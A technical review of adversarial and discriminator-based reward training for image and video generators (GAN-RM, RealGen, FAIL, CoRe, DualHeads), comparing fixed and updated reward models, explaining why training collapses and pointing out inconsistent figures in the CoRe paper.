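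These figures come from three rounds of training. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID fell to 66.20 after the first round, 64.98 after the second and 63.61 after the third, so about 70% of the improvement came before any refresh of the classifier. For SDXL, the total improvement was much smaller, and about half of it came in the first round. Liu, Zhan and colleagues report no run that kept the first classifier for all three rounds, so the later gains could come from the refreshed classifier or from more training.

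GAN-RM also puts less optimization pressure on its discriminator than GRPO or a reward gradient does. If a developer only picks the best of ten pictures, or fine-tunes the generator to reproduce those picks, no kind of picture can become more than ten times as common in one round. DPO has no such strict limit, but its pairs contain only pictures the generator made at the start of the round. A classifier that stays fixed for one round therefore mostly scores pictures similar to its training data.

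One part of GAN-RM resembles the self-labelled loop. After a first round of training, the classifier scores new outputs, and the highest-scoring ones join the training set as near-positives. The picture at rank $r$ gets the label $e^{-\alpha r}$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the labels fall with rank. If the classifier slightly overrates saturated colour, vivid outputs will be over-represented among these positives. When the classifier was tested on selecting finished pictures, this step raised PickScore only from 19.612 to 19.651. The general algorithm includes the step in every round, but Liu, Zhan and colleagues write that the positives in their three-round experiment were always the target images. If so, the loop could not have built up in that experiment.

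### Rewards from detectors of AI-made images

Developers can also use a discriminator that someone else has already trained. Detectors of AI-generated images are trained on large collections of photographs and generated pictures, usually from many generators. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu et al., 2025) uses two of these detectors as rewards to make pictures look more like photographs. Forensic-Chat, a multimodal language model, detects visible signs such as greasy skin and malformed hands. OmniAID detects subtler traces in noise and frequency patterns. A third score, for matching the prompt, discourages the generator from leaving out requested content. GRPO adds the three normalised scores and trains FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, for part of a run of about 230 steps. The rest of the run trains a language model that rewrites the user's prompt. The paper does not describe any updates to the detectors.

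Ye and colleagues did run into one form of distribution shift. GRPO's random variation, combined with shortened denoising, produced noisy and blurred pictures, which the detectors misjudged because they had not been trained on such pictures. The researchers therefore let the generator fully denoise every picture and confined the random variation to a few consecutive steps.

A generator can score better on a fixed detector without making its pictures more realistic. Suppose a detector has learned that photographs contain a certain pattern of camera noise. The generator can raise its score by adding that pattern to a face that still has plastic-looking skin. Training the detector on the altered pictures as negatives would stop it relying on the noise, but a fixed detector gets no such training. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where Detectors Fail* that optimising a generator on detector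 feedback alone may lead to degenerate or implausible pictures.

Ye and colleagues checked for evasion using a third detector called Effort and GPT-5, neither of which was used in training. GPT-5 rated pictures for realism and also chose the more realistic picture from pairs containing one generated picture and one real photograph. All the figures are percentages, and the three trained versions differ only in their reward.

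| Reward | Effort: real | GPT-5: real | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.61 |
| PickScore | 12.75 | 45.15 | 22.96 |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.46 | 39.00 | 19.12 |
| Detectors | 31.71 | 92.79 | 43.41 |

Training on the detectors clearly did more than fool those two networks. The increase on Effort is harder to interpret, because Effort does not track visible realism well. It gives GPT-Image-1 a score of 5.70 and the much older SDXL 8.44, though GPT-Image-1 won 34% of its comparisons with photographs and SDXL won 9%. The generator may now produce fewer real flaws, or it may have learned to hide traces that several detectors rely on. Training a new detector on RealGen's pictures would test this more directly. If the new detector learned to separate them from photographs as easily as FLUX.1-dev's, the traces would have changed without becoming rarer.

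With rewritten prompts, RealGen won 50.15% of comparisons with photographs, so GPT-5 could no longer tell them apart. However, PickScore fell from 23.58 to 21.75 and HPSv3 from 13.61 to 11.11. The rewritten prompts ask for imperfections and add phrases such as "shot on iPhone", and preference models may undervalue convincing snapshots. People may also like these images less, but comparisons that judge only realism can't show whether they do.

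The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a released generator trained with the same kind of reward. The developers combined a detector of AI-made images with rewards for undistorted shapes, human preference and accurate text. They relied mainly on DPO with human ratings, for 4,000 steps, and used GRPO only for a final refinement of 300 steps. Short runs like this one and RealGen's give the generator limited time to find a fixed detector's mistakes.

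### Two ways to train against an updated discriminator

*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) offers the closest comparison on images between a reward model trained once and one that keeps learning. It treats fine-tuning as imitation learning, in which a system learns from examples to behave like an expert. The expert was Google's image model Gemini 3 Pro, also called Nano Banana Pro, which supplied 13,000 reference images, one for each prompt. The generator being trained was FLUX.1-dev.

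The discriminator in most of their experiments is Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes both the picture and the prompt as input. It can therefore detect when a well-drawn picture shows the wrong animal, which the DINO reward in Adv-GRPO cannot. Before the adversarial stage, the generator learns to reproduce the expert images directly, and the discriminator trains alone for 25 steps. Each adversarial step uses 32 prompts, with three generated pictures and one expert image per prompt, and 400 steps make one pass through the data.

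*FAIL* has two versions. FAIL-PD (for "pathwise derivative") follows the reward gradient:

1. The generator makes several pictures for each prompt.
2. The discriminator updates, with expert images as positives and the new pictures as negatives.
3. The program blends each generated picture $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$, as in flow-matching training, to get $x_t$ at a random $t$.
4. The generator takes one denoising step, and the program works out which finished picture $x_0'$ that step points to.
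5. The updated discriminator scores $x_0'$, and the gradient of that score passes back through the single step into the generator's weights.

The formula for $x_0'$ simplifies to

$$x_0' = x_0 + \frac{\Delta t}{1-t-\Delta t}\Big(v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\Big)$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $\Delta t$ the step, which is negative because denoising lowers $t$. The bracket is the generator's prediction error. With 28 equal steps and $t = 0.5$, the fraction is −1/15, so the discriminator sees the original picture altered by a fifteenth of that error. This keeps $x_0'$ close to a picture that the generator really makes, and it avoids the cost of going back through all 28 steps.

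FAIL-PG (for "policy gradient") shares the first two stages but needs only the discriminator's score:

1. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and the discriminator updates on them and the expert images.
2. Each picture earns the reward $r = -\log(1-\sigma(D))$, where $D$ is the updated discriminator's raw output.
3. The program turns the rewards in each group into advantages, as in GRPO.
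4. The generator takes a clipped update, with a KL penalty towards its reference version.

FAIL-PG estimates the probabilities of its pictures from the flow-matching loss instead of adding noise during sampling, as Flow-GRPO does. If the new weights predict the velocity for a picture more accurately than the old ones did, FAIL-PG treats the picture as more likely than before. It calculates the ratio of new to old probability as the exponential of the fall in loss.

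### The same expert images, with and without updates

For the trained-once version, Ma and colleagues built a reward model with the same architecture as the discriminator, trained it for one pass to prefer expert images over the generator's outputs, and then froze it. In the table, UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well images follow their prompts, and HPSv3 and UnifiedReward estimate overall quality or preference. None of the four was a training reward.

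| | Steps | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 | 3.30 |
| Fine-tuned on expert images | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.31 |
| Frozen reward, reward gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 | 3.34 |
| Frozen reward, reward gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 | 3.26 |
| Frozen reward, policy gradient | 50 | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 | 3.23 |
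| Online DPO | 400 | 62.83 | 84.25 | 10.73 | 3.42 |
| FAIL-PD | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.39 |
| FAIL-PD | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 | 3.45 |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 | 3.44 |

With the frozen reward, the reward-gradient run was ahead of ordinary fine-tuning after 50 steps. By step 400 it had fallen below ordinary fine-tuning on UniGen-Bench and HPSv3 and matched it on DPG-Bench. On UnifiedReward it scored below even the untrained generator, although its training reward had risen. At step 50, the policy-gradient run was already worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every measure. With an updated discriminator, FAIL-PD was well ahead at step 400 and still improving at step 800.

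Ma and colleagues blame the frozen reward's failure on the small number of expert images, which they think made the reward model too weak to point reliably towards high quality. But the updated discriminator had the same 13,000 expert images. It also trained on 96 new images from the current generator at every step, which reflected whatever the generator had most recently learned to exploit.

The two set-ups differed in loss function as well as in updating. The frozen reward model learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the *FAIL* discriminator classified each picture separately. Ma and colleagues also give only one figure for each setting, all from automatic judges, so small gaps mean little. But the frozen run's fall between steps 50 and 400 happened within one set-up, so the difference in loss function does not explain it.

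Online DPO has no learned discriminator, so it helps show where the benefit comes from. It always treats the expert image as the winner and the current generator's image as the loser. At 400 steps it beat FAIL-PD on three of the four measures. Using fresh outputs as negatives may therefore account for much of the gain over the frozen reward. FAIL-PG beat online DPO on all four measures. Ma and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can reward a generated image that is as good as the expert's, while online DPO always rejects it, and that graded scores carry more information than a win or loss.

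Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison with language models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a smaller student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, with a discriminator that told the two models' answers apart. They tested a fixed discriminator and one that kept learning, both with the Bradley-Terry loss. The fixed discriminator was first trained for two passes on answers from a frozen student. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from GPT-5-Chat's style. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no reward hacking in a schedule of about 2,400 steps. Training the updated discriminator with a classification loss instead gave slightly worse results than Bradley-Terry. If that carries over to images, the loss function is unlikely to explain why the frozen reward failed in *FAIL*.

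Updating the discriminator takes very little time. In Ma and colleagues' timings, this took 0.79 of the 52.73 seconds of a FAIL-PD step and 1.04 of the 91.85 seconds of a FAIL-PG step, or between 1% and 2%. Generating the images and updating the generator took nearly all the rest, and training against a frozen reward requires both too.

### Updating did not prevent every collapse

FAIL-PG passed 3.43 on UnifiedReward within 50 steps but collapsed after about 450, even though its discriminator was still learning. FAIL-PD improved more slowly but was still gaining at step 2,000, where it reached 3.48. Its images also kept getting closer to the expert images. The distance between the two sets, measured in the feature space of a separate vision network, fell from 3.84 after 800 steps to 2.24 after 2,000. The untrained generator scored 18.26 on this measure, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 9.60.

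Ma and colleagues think the collapse came from the kind of signal the generator received. A reward gradient indicates how to change each picture, whereas a single number only indicates which pictures to make more often, which may not keep the generator close to natural images over a long run. The discriminator might also have begun to recognise individual expert images, since the collapse came soon after it had seen each of them once, but FAIL-PD went through the same images about five times without collapsing.

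Their remedy supports part of this account. For each picture, they estimated how far the generator had moved from its reference version, and they excluded pictures more than two standard deviations above the batch average from the update. With this filter, FAIL-PG ran for 800 steps without collapsing and reached 65.49 on UniGen-Bench. Evidently, a few pictures on which the generator had drifted unusually far had been dominating the updates. The experiment does not show whether the filter would still work at 2,000 steps.

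Work on language models suggests another weakness in pairing GRPO with an updated discriminator. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows that the discriminator's loss favours equal scores within a group. For a generated answer with score $s$ and a reference with score 0, the Bradley-Terry loss is $\log(1+e^{s})$. Two answers with scores of −1 and +1 give an average loss of 0.81, while two answers that both score 0 give 0.69. The discriminator can therefore lower its loss by shrinking the score differences that GRPO needs, and once they are small, noise can easily change the ranking. The loss on generated pictures in *FAIL* has the same form, and FAIL-PG divides by the standard deviation within each group, which would magnify the noise. FAIL-PD makes no comparison within groups. This difference could help explain why only FAIL-PG collapsed, but nobody has tested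 this explanation on images.

A discriminator that learns only from the latest outputs can also become unreliable on earlier ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), another paper on language models, keeps older comparisons in the discriminator's training data to stabilize the reward, while the student still learns from new answers.

Initial fine-tuning on expert images also mattered. When Ma and colleagues skipped it, FAIL-PD reached only 55.23 on UniGen-Bench after 800 steps, compared with 63.38 with fine-tuning, though its HPSv3 score was slightly higher. Without fine-tuning, FAIL-PG and online DPO could collapse within about 100 steps.

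### Which network should judge?

Ma and colleagues tried three networks as the basis of the discriminator, each for 400 steps. DINOv3, a vision network, takes only the picture as input. Qwen3-VL also takes the prompt. A copy of FLUX.1-dev takes the prompt and the compressed form of the picture that the generator works with, so the picture doesn't have to be decoded into pixels.

| Discriminator | FAIL-PD: UniGen-Bench | FAIL-PD: HPSv3 | FAIL-PG: UniGen-Bench | FAIL-PG: HPSv3 |
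|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

The choice of discriminator changed FAIL-PD's HPSv3 score by about two points and FAIL-PG's by only 0.1. FAIL-PD follows the gradient through the discriminator's features, so it can exploit a weakness in them more directly. The two methods differed much less on UniGen-Bench, where scores varied by 2.1 points for FAIL-PD and 1.4 for FAIL-PG. DINOv3 was the weakest choice for FAIL-PD, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its smaller capacity and its lack of access to the prompt.

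### Adding the discriminator to a fixed preference model

A developer can keep a preference model fixed and add a discriminator that is updated during training. Ma and colleagues tested this with HPSv3 as the fixed reward. For the reward-gradient version, they added the two losses. For the policy-gradient version, they normalised the two scores separately and then added them.

| Reward | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 (trained, except discriminator only) | UnifiedReward |
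|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient: discriminator only | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.39 |
| Reward gradient: HPSv3 only | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.43 |
| Reward gradient: both | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 | 3.48 |
| Policy gradient: discriminator only | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Policy gradient: HPSv3 only | 61.27 | 84.11 | 12.56 | 3.45 |
| Policy gradient: both | 64.27 | 84.70 | 11.75 | 3.45 |

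Ma and colleagues describe the reward-gradient run on HPSv3 alone as reward hacking in which the prompt-following scores degrade significantly. The scores are lower than in the discriminator-only run, but higher than the untrained generator's (58.50 against 51.84 on UniGen-Bench) and about level with those from ordinary fine-tuning. The sample pictures are stronger evidence of hacking. Ma and colleagues describe them as oversaturated, with unnatural fine detail, and adding the discriminator reduced both faults in the paper's examples.

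With the reward gradient, adding the discriminator raised all four scores above those from HPSv3 alone, including the HPSv3 score itself. With the policy gradient, it raised UniGen-Bench by three points but lowered HPSv3 from 12.56 to 11.75, while UnifiedReward barely changed. The lost HPSv3 points may have come from exploiting the reward, in which case losing them is an improvement, or from pictures that people prefer. These automatic scores cannot show which explanation is right, but human comparisons could. The discriminator alone also scored slightly higher on UniGen-Bench than either combination, so adding HPSv3 made the model slightly worse at following prompts.

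Training on HPSv3 may not be necessary for a high HPSv3 score. FAIL-PD with the FLUX.1-dev discriminator reached 12.35 without it, slightly above the 12.21 of the reward-gradient run that trained only on HPSv3.

### What the expert images could not supply

To compare their models with other generators, Ma and colleagues turned on classifier-free guidance, as in normal use, and replaced the Qwen judge on UniGen-Bench with Gemini 2.5 Pro. FLUX.1-dev scored 61.30 on UniGen-Bench, FAIL-PG 72.64 and FAIL-PD 73.70. FAIL-PD also beat FAIL-PG on DPG-Bench and HPSv3. In the short experiments without guidance, FAIL-PG had improved faster and was ahead at 400 steps.

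FLUX.1-dev remained weak at rendering text. FAIL-PD raised its score from 32.18 to 52.87, but Qwen-Image scores 76.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their method refines abilities the generator already has and cannot create ones it did not learn in its original training. They also warn that adversarial training is still sensitive to its settings and to network design, and that the generator will copy any bias in the expert images.

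They name the amount of data as another open question, since they had only 13,000 expert images. Cutting the set to 4,000 lowered FAIL-PD's UniGen-Bench score from 63.38 to 60.04 and FAIL-PG's from 64.75 to 63.36, but hardly changed their HPSv3 scores. With an updated discriminator and only 4,000 expert images, both versions still beat the best result of the frozen reward model, which was trained on all 13,000.

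## Why can training collapse even when the reward model keeps seeing real data?

FAIL-PG collapsed while its discriminator was still learning from expert images, so fresh reference data do not guarantee stable training. The most direct evidence on why this happens comes from video. In *CoRe*, published in September 2026, Su, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared three rewards in the same setting: one fixed, one continually refitted, and one refitted with extra anchors. There seems to be no equivalent comparison on still images, though several image experiments cover parts of it.

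The reward model in these experiments scores latents, the compressed form in which the generator builds a video before a decoder turns it into pixels. It passes features from the generator's eighth block of layers to a small head, which is the only part that refitting changes. The head outputs a raw score, or logit, which the sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1.

The head learns from pairs of videos, one preferred and one rejected for the same prompt. Su and colleagues call both videos real, but the dataset they name consists of generated ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues built it for *VideoDPO* (2024) by making four videos per prompt with the generator they wanted to improve, then keeping those with the highest and lowest automatic scores. Unless Su and colleagues replaced the videos, their "real data" was made by older generators and selected by a scoring formula. "Reference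 videos" is a safer name for the preferred ones.

### What a fixed reward did

With the head frozen and no other restraint, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Adding the ordinary flow-matching loss on dataset videos slowed the decline but did not stop it.

| Step | Training reward | Score, dataset videos | Score, generated videos | Motion | Imaging quality | Spread |
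|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 0.74 |

The motion score is the percentage of test videos that show clear movement, as measured by VBench, a standard set of automatic video tests. Of the 72 test videos, the number that showed clear movement fell from 49 to 20. The reward model gave the dataset videos roughly the same score throughout, so it had hardly drifted on them, but it scored the generated videos higher as they stopped moving.

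Su and colleagues also measured where the generated videos lay among the features that enter the head. If generated and dataset videos were well mixed, about half of a video's nearest neighbours would come from the other group. Under a fixed reward, only 1.3% did. The spread of the generated videos also fell from 1.16 to 0.74, where spread is the typical distance from a generated video to its ten nearest generated neighbours, divided by the same distance among dataset videos. The generated videos had therefore bunched together, and they had done so beyond the high-scoring end of the dataset videos, where the head had no labels. The separation is weak evidence on its own, because generated videos may have been easy to tell apart from dataset videos before training began. The fall in spread is more convincing because the table includes its starting value.

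Scoring latents probably speeds up this failure. When a reward model scores finished video, the decoder can filter out part of a change in the latents before it reaches the reward model, whereas a latent reward model responds to the change directly. The gradient also passes through just one denoising step, and the generator and the reward model share layers, so an update can alter the features that the reward head uses. The damage is also easy to miss because developers rarely decode half-finished latents to look at them. The failure was fast in *CoRe*, but none of its runs scored decoded video, so they don't show how much of the speed came from using latents.

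How long a fixed reward lasted depended on which features it used. Heads built on four different blocks of the generator lasted between 290 and 850 updates before the motion score fell below 30. The better a head's scores tracked imaging quality, the longer it lasted. Accuracy on held-out pairs predicted this less well, since the head on block 16 was more accurate than the one on block 4 (71.6% against 68.2%) but failed sooner (after 290 updates against 420).

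A fixed latent reward does not always make videos static. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with such a reward, alternating the reward updates with ordinary fine-tuning on real videos. At the lower of two resolutions, its VBench motion score rose from 68.06 to 76.39, and people preferred its results to those of three other training methods. The generator was larger, and professional annotators had labelled the reward model's training videos specifically for motion quality.

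### The refitted reward also failed

In the next set of runs, Su and colleagues refitted the head before every generator update, using the dataset pairs and the generator's latest videos. The generator still had to reach an absolute score of 0.9. None of these runs used the kernel anchor described below, and only the generator's learning rate varied between them.

| Learning rate | Step | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average of six scores |
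|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 | 82.01 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 400 | 70.83 | 62.79 | 96.32 | 81.02 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 | 71.88 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 400 | 77.78 | 65.60 | 96.59 | 82.67 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.42 |

Both runs first produced more movement than the original generator and then almost none. The subject consistency score rose steadily because a subject that never moves looks the same in every frame, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the generator was improving.

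The dataset may explain part of the slide towards still videos. *VideoDPO*'s automatic score includes five measures that compare frames. Four of them (stable subjects, stable backgrounds, little flicker and smooth motion) are easiest to score well on when nothing moves, and only the fifth rewards movement. A head trained on those pairs could learn to score still videos higher. However, when Su and colleagues resumed the slower run from step 300 with pairs chosen for motion, the motion score still fell from 75.0 at step 325 to 47.2 at step 400, so something other than the labels was driving the fall. Averaging the generator's weights over recent steps only slowed it.

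### Absolute and relative targets

That push came largely from the target of 0.9. The refitted head could barely tell generated videos from reference videos, and it gave both a score of about 0.55. Even a generator whose videos matched the references perfectly would therefore have scored 0.35 below the target. If an update raised the score of the generated videos, the next refit could lower it again, because the head learns to rank generated videos below the references.

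*CoRe* replaces the absolute target with the score of a reference video for the same prompt, with the same amount of added noise:

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_{\text{gen}} - \delta\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit and $\delta$ is a tolerance, set to zero. The table compares the two targets using scores between 0 and 1. Using logits instead changes the size of the second shortfall but not the point where it reaches zero.

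| Generated video | Matched reference | Shortfall from 0.9 | Shortfall from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |

The gradient of this hinge loss with respect to the shortfall is the same size whether the shortfall is large or small, and is zero once there is no shortfall. During training, the relative version of the loss had zero gradient in 44% of the generator's steps, while the absolute version never did.

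The constant push is harmful because it has little useful direction. If a head can barely distinguish good videos from bad ones, the gradient of its score depends mostly on accidents of the latest fit, and a generator trained to keep raising that score will follow them. An experiment on still images shows the damage an uninformative reward can do. In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO against several frozen latent reward models. One of them ranked the correct prompt above all the altered ones for only 29% of test images, and training on it lowered HPSv3 from 6.66 to −2.46. Training on a reward model that did so for 97% raised HPSv3 to 8.07.

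A relative target does not remove all of the upward pressure on scores. If generated and reference videos have the same distribution of scores, the generated video will score lower in about half of the pairs by chance. The hinge loss pushes the generator's scores up in those pairs and never pushes them down in the others, so the net pressure is still upward.

The idea of scoring generated pictures relative to real ones is older than reward fine-tuning. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, pointed out that standard adversarial training pushes the discriminator's output on generated pictures toward 1, although it should be 1/2 when they perfectly match real ones. Her discriminator instead estimates the probability that a real picture is more realistic than a generated one, using the difference between their raw scores as the Bradley-Terry model does. With an averaged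 version of this loss, she trained a generator of 256-by-256-pixel pictures from only 2,011 examples, which the standard method could not do. Her generator's loss is smooth, so its gradient is still at half strength when the two scores are equal, whereas the hinge in *CoRe* gives no gradient at that point.

Matching by prompt matters because some prompts allow higher scores than others. If the best possible picture for one prompt scores 0.7 and for another 0.95, a shared target of 0.9 is impossible for the first and too easy for the second. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking in still images partly to such shared targets. It describes the usual loss as $C - R(x)$, with one constant $C$ for every prompt. But a constant drops out of the gradient, so the value of $C$ cannot affect training in this form. The problem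 is instead that the loss has no stopping point.

Their results fit this reading. They estimated a separate bound for each prompt from 50 sample pictures. With these bounds alone, 13.7% of pictures beat the original generator's on all four rewards, against 13.4% for the best multi-reward run with a shared target. The full method reached 17.1%, but it also moves each picture's scores towards those of the best pictures for the same prompt and drops rewards that show early signs of collapse, so the gain could come from either change.

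The cleanest comparison in *CoRe* starts several runs from the same checkpoint and changes only the generator's objective.

| | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Absolute target, 100 steps | 56.94 | 64.09 | 96.74 |
| Relative target, 100 steps | 69.44 | 65.85 | 95.88 |

The relative target kept motion at its original level and halved the loss of imaging quality. The difference in motion amounts to nine of the 72 test videos, with one run per setting, so the evidence is only suggestive. It agrees with the longer runs, in which the absolute target removed nearly all movement.

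### Low-quality examples as a third class

A head that only compares reference videos with generated ones can succeed by spotting some harmless trace of the generator. The generator then learns to hide the trace, and its videos get no better. To prevent this, Su and colleagues add the rejected videos from the dataset as a third class. The loss for the head is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \log\!\big(1+e^{\,\ell_{\text{gen}}-\ell_{\text{ref}}}\big) + 0.5\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\ell_{\text{rej}}-\ell_{\text{ref}}}\big)$$

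Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses. The first falls when the reference video scores higher than the generated one, and the second falls when the reference video scores higher than the rejected one. Both videos in the second pair come from the dataset, so the reward model cannot tell them apart by detecting traces of the current generator.

Consider three made-up heads. One responds only to the generator's trace, another only to quality, and the last to both.

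| The head responds to | Reference | Rejected | Generated | First term | Second term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Quality only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With the first term alone, a head that detects the trace has a lower loss than one that judges quality. The second term reverses that order. But a head that uses both the trace and quality has the lowest loss, so the third class makes learning quality useful while learning the trace still reduces the loss. The second term also remains informative when the generated videos become hard to tell from the references.

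The image generator *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) used a reward model with a similar three-level ranking. Its developers assumed that real images are better than pictures from the fine-tuned generator, which are better than those from the pre-trained generator, so they needed no human comparisons. But because real images always rank highest, a reward model can get every comparison with a real image right just by recognising which picture was generated. Separating quality from being real would require low-quality real photographs.

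No run in *CoRe* removes the third class, so its effect is unmeasured. The class was evidently not enough to keep training stable, because the runs that optimized for an absolute score collapsed even though they differed from the final method only in the generator's objective. If the rejected videos are the lowest-scoring of four generated ones, they also differ from the intended examples, which were real videos with a specific fault such as unstable motion.

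### The two anchors

A generated video can match the score of a reference video without resembling it, particularly when the head is weak. The kernel anchor therefore compares the features that enter the head. If $z$ is the feature vector, scaled to length one, the penalty is

$$\lambda_k\left[1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_{\text{gen}} - z_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is 0 when the two vectors coincide, 0.39 when they are $\sigma$ apart and 0.99 at $3\sigma$. Its slope is steepest at $\sigma$ and about 18 times smaller at $3\sigma$. The anchor can therefore keep a generator close to the references if it is still near them, but it has little effect on one that has already moved far away.

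The flow-matching anchor is the generator's ordinary training loss, applied to the dataset videos. It keeps the generator's output close to those videos. Because the reward model uses the generator's layers, the anchor also slows the drift of the features that the scores depend on.

Adding the kernel anchor to the relative target raised motion by another 12 to 15 points, but subject consistency among moving videos fell from 0.95 to 0.90. Su and colleagues think the generator copies camera and object movements from the matched reference. Imaging quality also fell on videos without movement, from 70.4 to 66.2, which they attribute to the look of the lower-resolution training videos. The source of those videos may matter too, since even the best of four videos from a weaker generator may be a poor example to imitate. The three generators that Liu and colleagues set out to improve scored between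 79.3 and 81.0 on VBench, while Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B started at 83.96.

### Gains, costs and conflicting figures

The complete method raised the VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92 and the VBench-2.0 total from 56.3 to 58.03. The largest gain was in controllability, from 33.8 to 38.29. Training took about two hours on four H100 processors. Supervising the reward at two noise levels instead of one raised the VBench total only to 85.17 and took 2.3 times as long.

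The more detailed figures in *CoRe* are inconsistent. It gives three different sets of results for the fixed reward at step 500.

| Where the figures appear | Motion | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of the fixed reward | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| Main ablation | 67.06 | 60.01 |
| Appendix | 68.1 | 60.0 |

The last two probably describe the same run, with a misprint in one of them, since no whole number of videos out of 72 gives 67.06%. The first, from the diagnosis, must come from a different run or evaluation, because motion falls sharply while imaging quality holds up, and the other two show the reverse. A chart of the restrained run also shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates, although the diagnosis reports a rise from 0.636 to 0.742 over the first 1,000.

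The disagreement over the final method matters more. The appendix lists two versions, with different weights $\lambda_k$ for the kernel anchor.

| | Motion | Imaging | Aesthetics | Subject | Background | Smoothness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 68.06 | 67.91 | 60.34 | 96.35 | 97.00 | 98.66 | 81.4 |
| Final method, main text | 86.72 | 64.40 | 64.47 | 92.89 | 98.21 | 97.61 | 84.1 |
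| Final method, appendix, $\lambda_k=0.05$ | 81.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 81.0 |
| Final method, appendix, $\lambda_k=0.03$ | 84.7 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 91.2 | 94.7 | 97.5 | 81.4 |

The method improves the average by almost three points according to the main text, but according to the appendix it increases motion, worsens the other five scores and leaves the average no higher than before. The main text's motion score of 86.72 is also impossible with 72 videos, since 62 moving videos would give 86.11 and 63 would give 87.50. Both sets of results support the claim that the final method avoided static output, but only the main text's results support the claim that it improved the videos overall.

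The runs were short, too. They started from a shared checkpoint trained for 100 generator updates, and the final method added 100 more according to the written description, or up to 200 according to the step numbers. At a similar point, after 200 generator updates, the slower run with an absolute target still had a motion score of 77.78, and it had averaged 83.60 at its peak. Its collapse appeared only at the next reported checkpoint, 350 updates later. *CoRe* therefore shows that a relative target and anchors prevent an early decline, but it does not follow the final method long enough to rule out a later one.

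### The nearest tests on still images

Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues (2026), in *DualHeads*, come closest to the same set-up on pictures. They fine-tuned generators that need only four denoising steps, using two small heads on a frozen network. The reward head learns which of several pictures for one prompt an outside evaluator, such as a text-recognition program, scores higher. The reference head learns to tell reference images from generated ones. Training refits both heads throughout, and the generator maximises a weighted sum of their outputs:

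$$\lambda_D\, D(x) + \lambda_R\, R(x)$$

Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92 and the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.90. But the reward head learns only from generated images, so these results do not show whether a reward model that also learns from reference images can fail, as the one in *CoRe* did.

In *DualHeads*, the reward labels within each group of pictures average one half unless some of them hit a limit. Even in a group of excellent pictures, some get lower labels than others, so the reward head keeps pushing the generator to score higher. The reference head counters this push. With ideal heads, it acts as a KL penalty of strength $\lambda_D/\lambda_R$ that pulls the generator towards the reference images. *CoRe* instead switches the reward off once a generated video scores as high as its reference.

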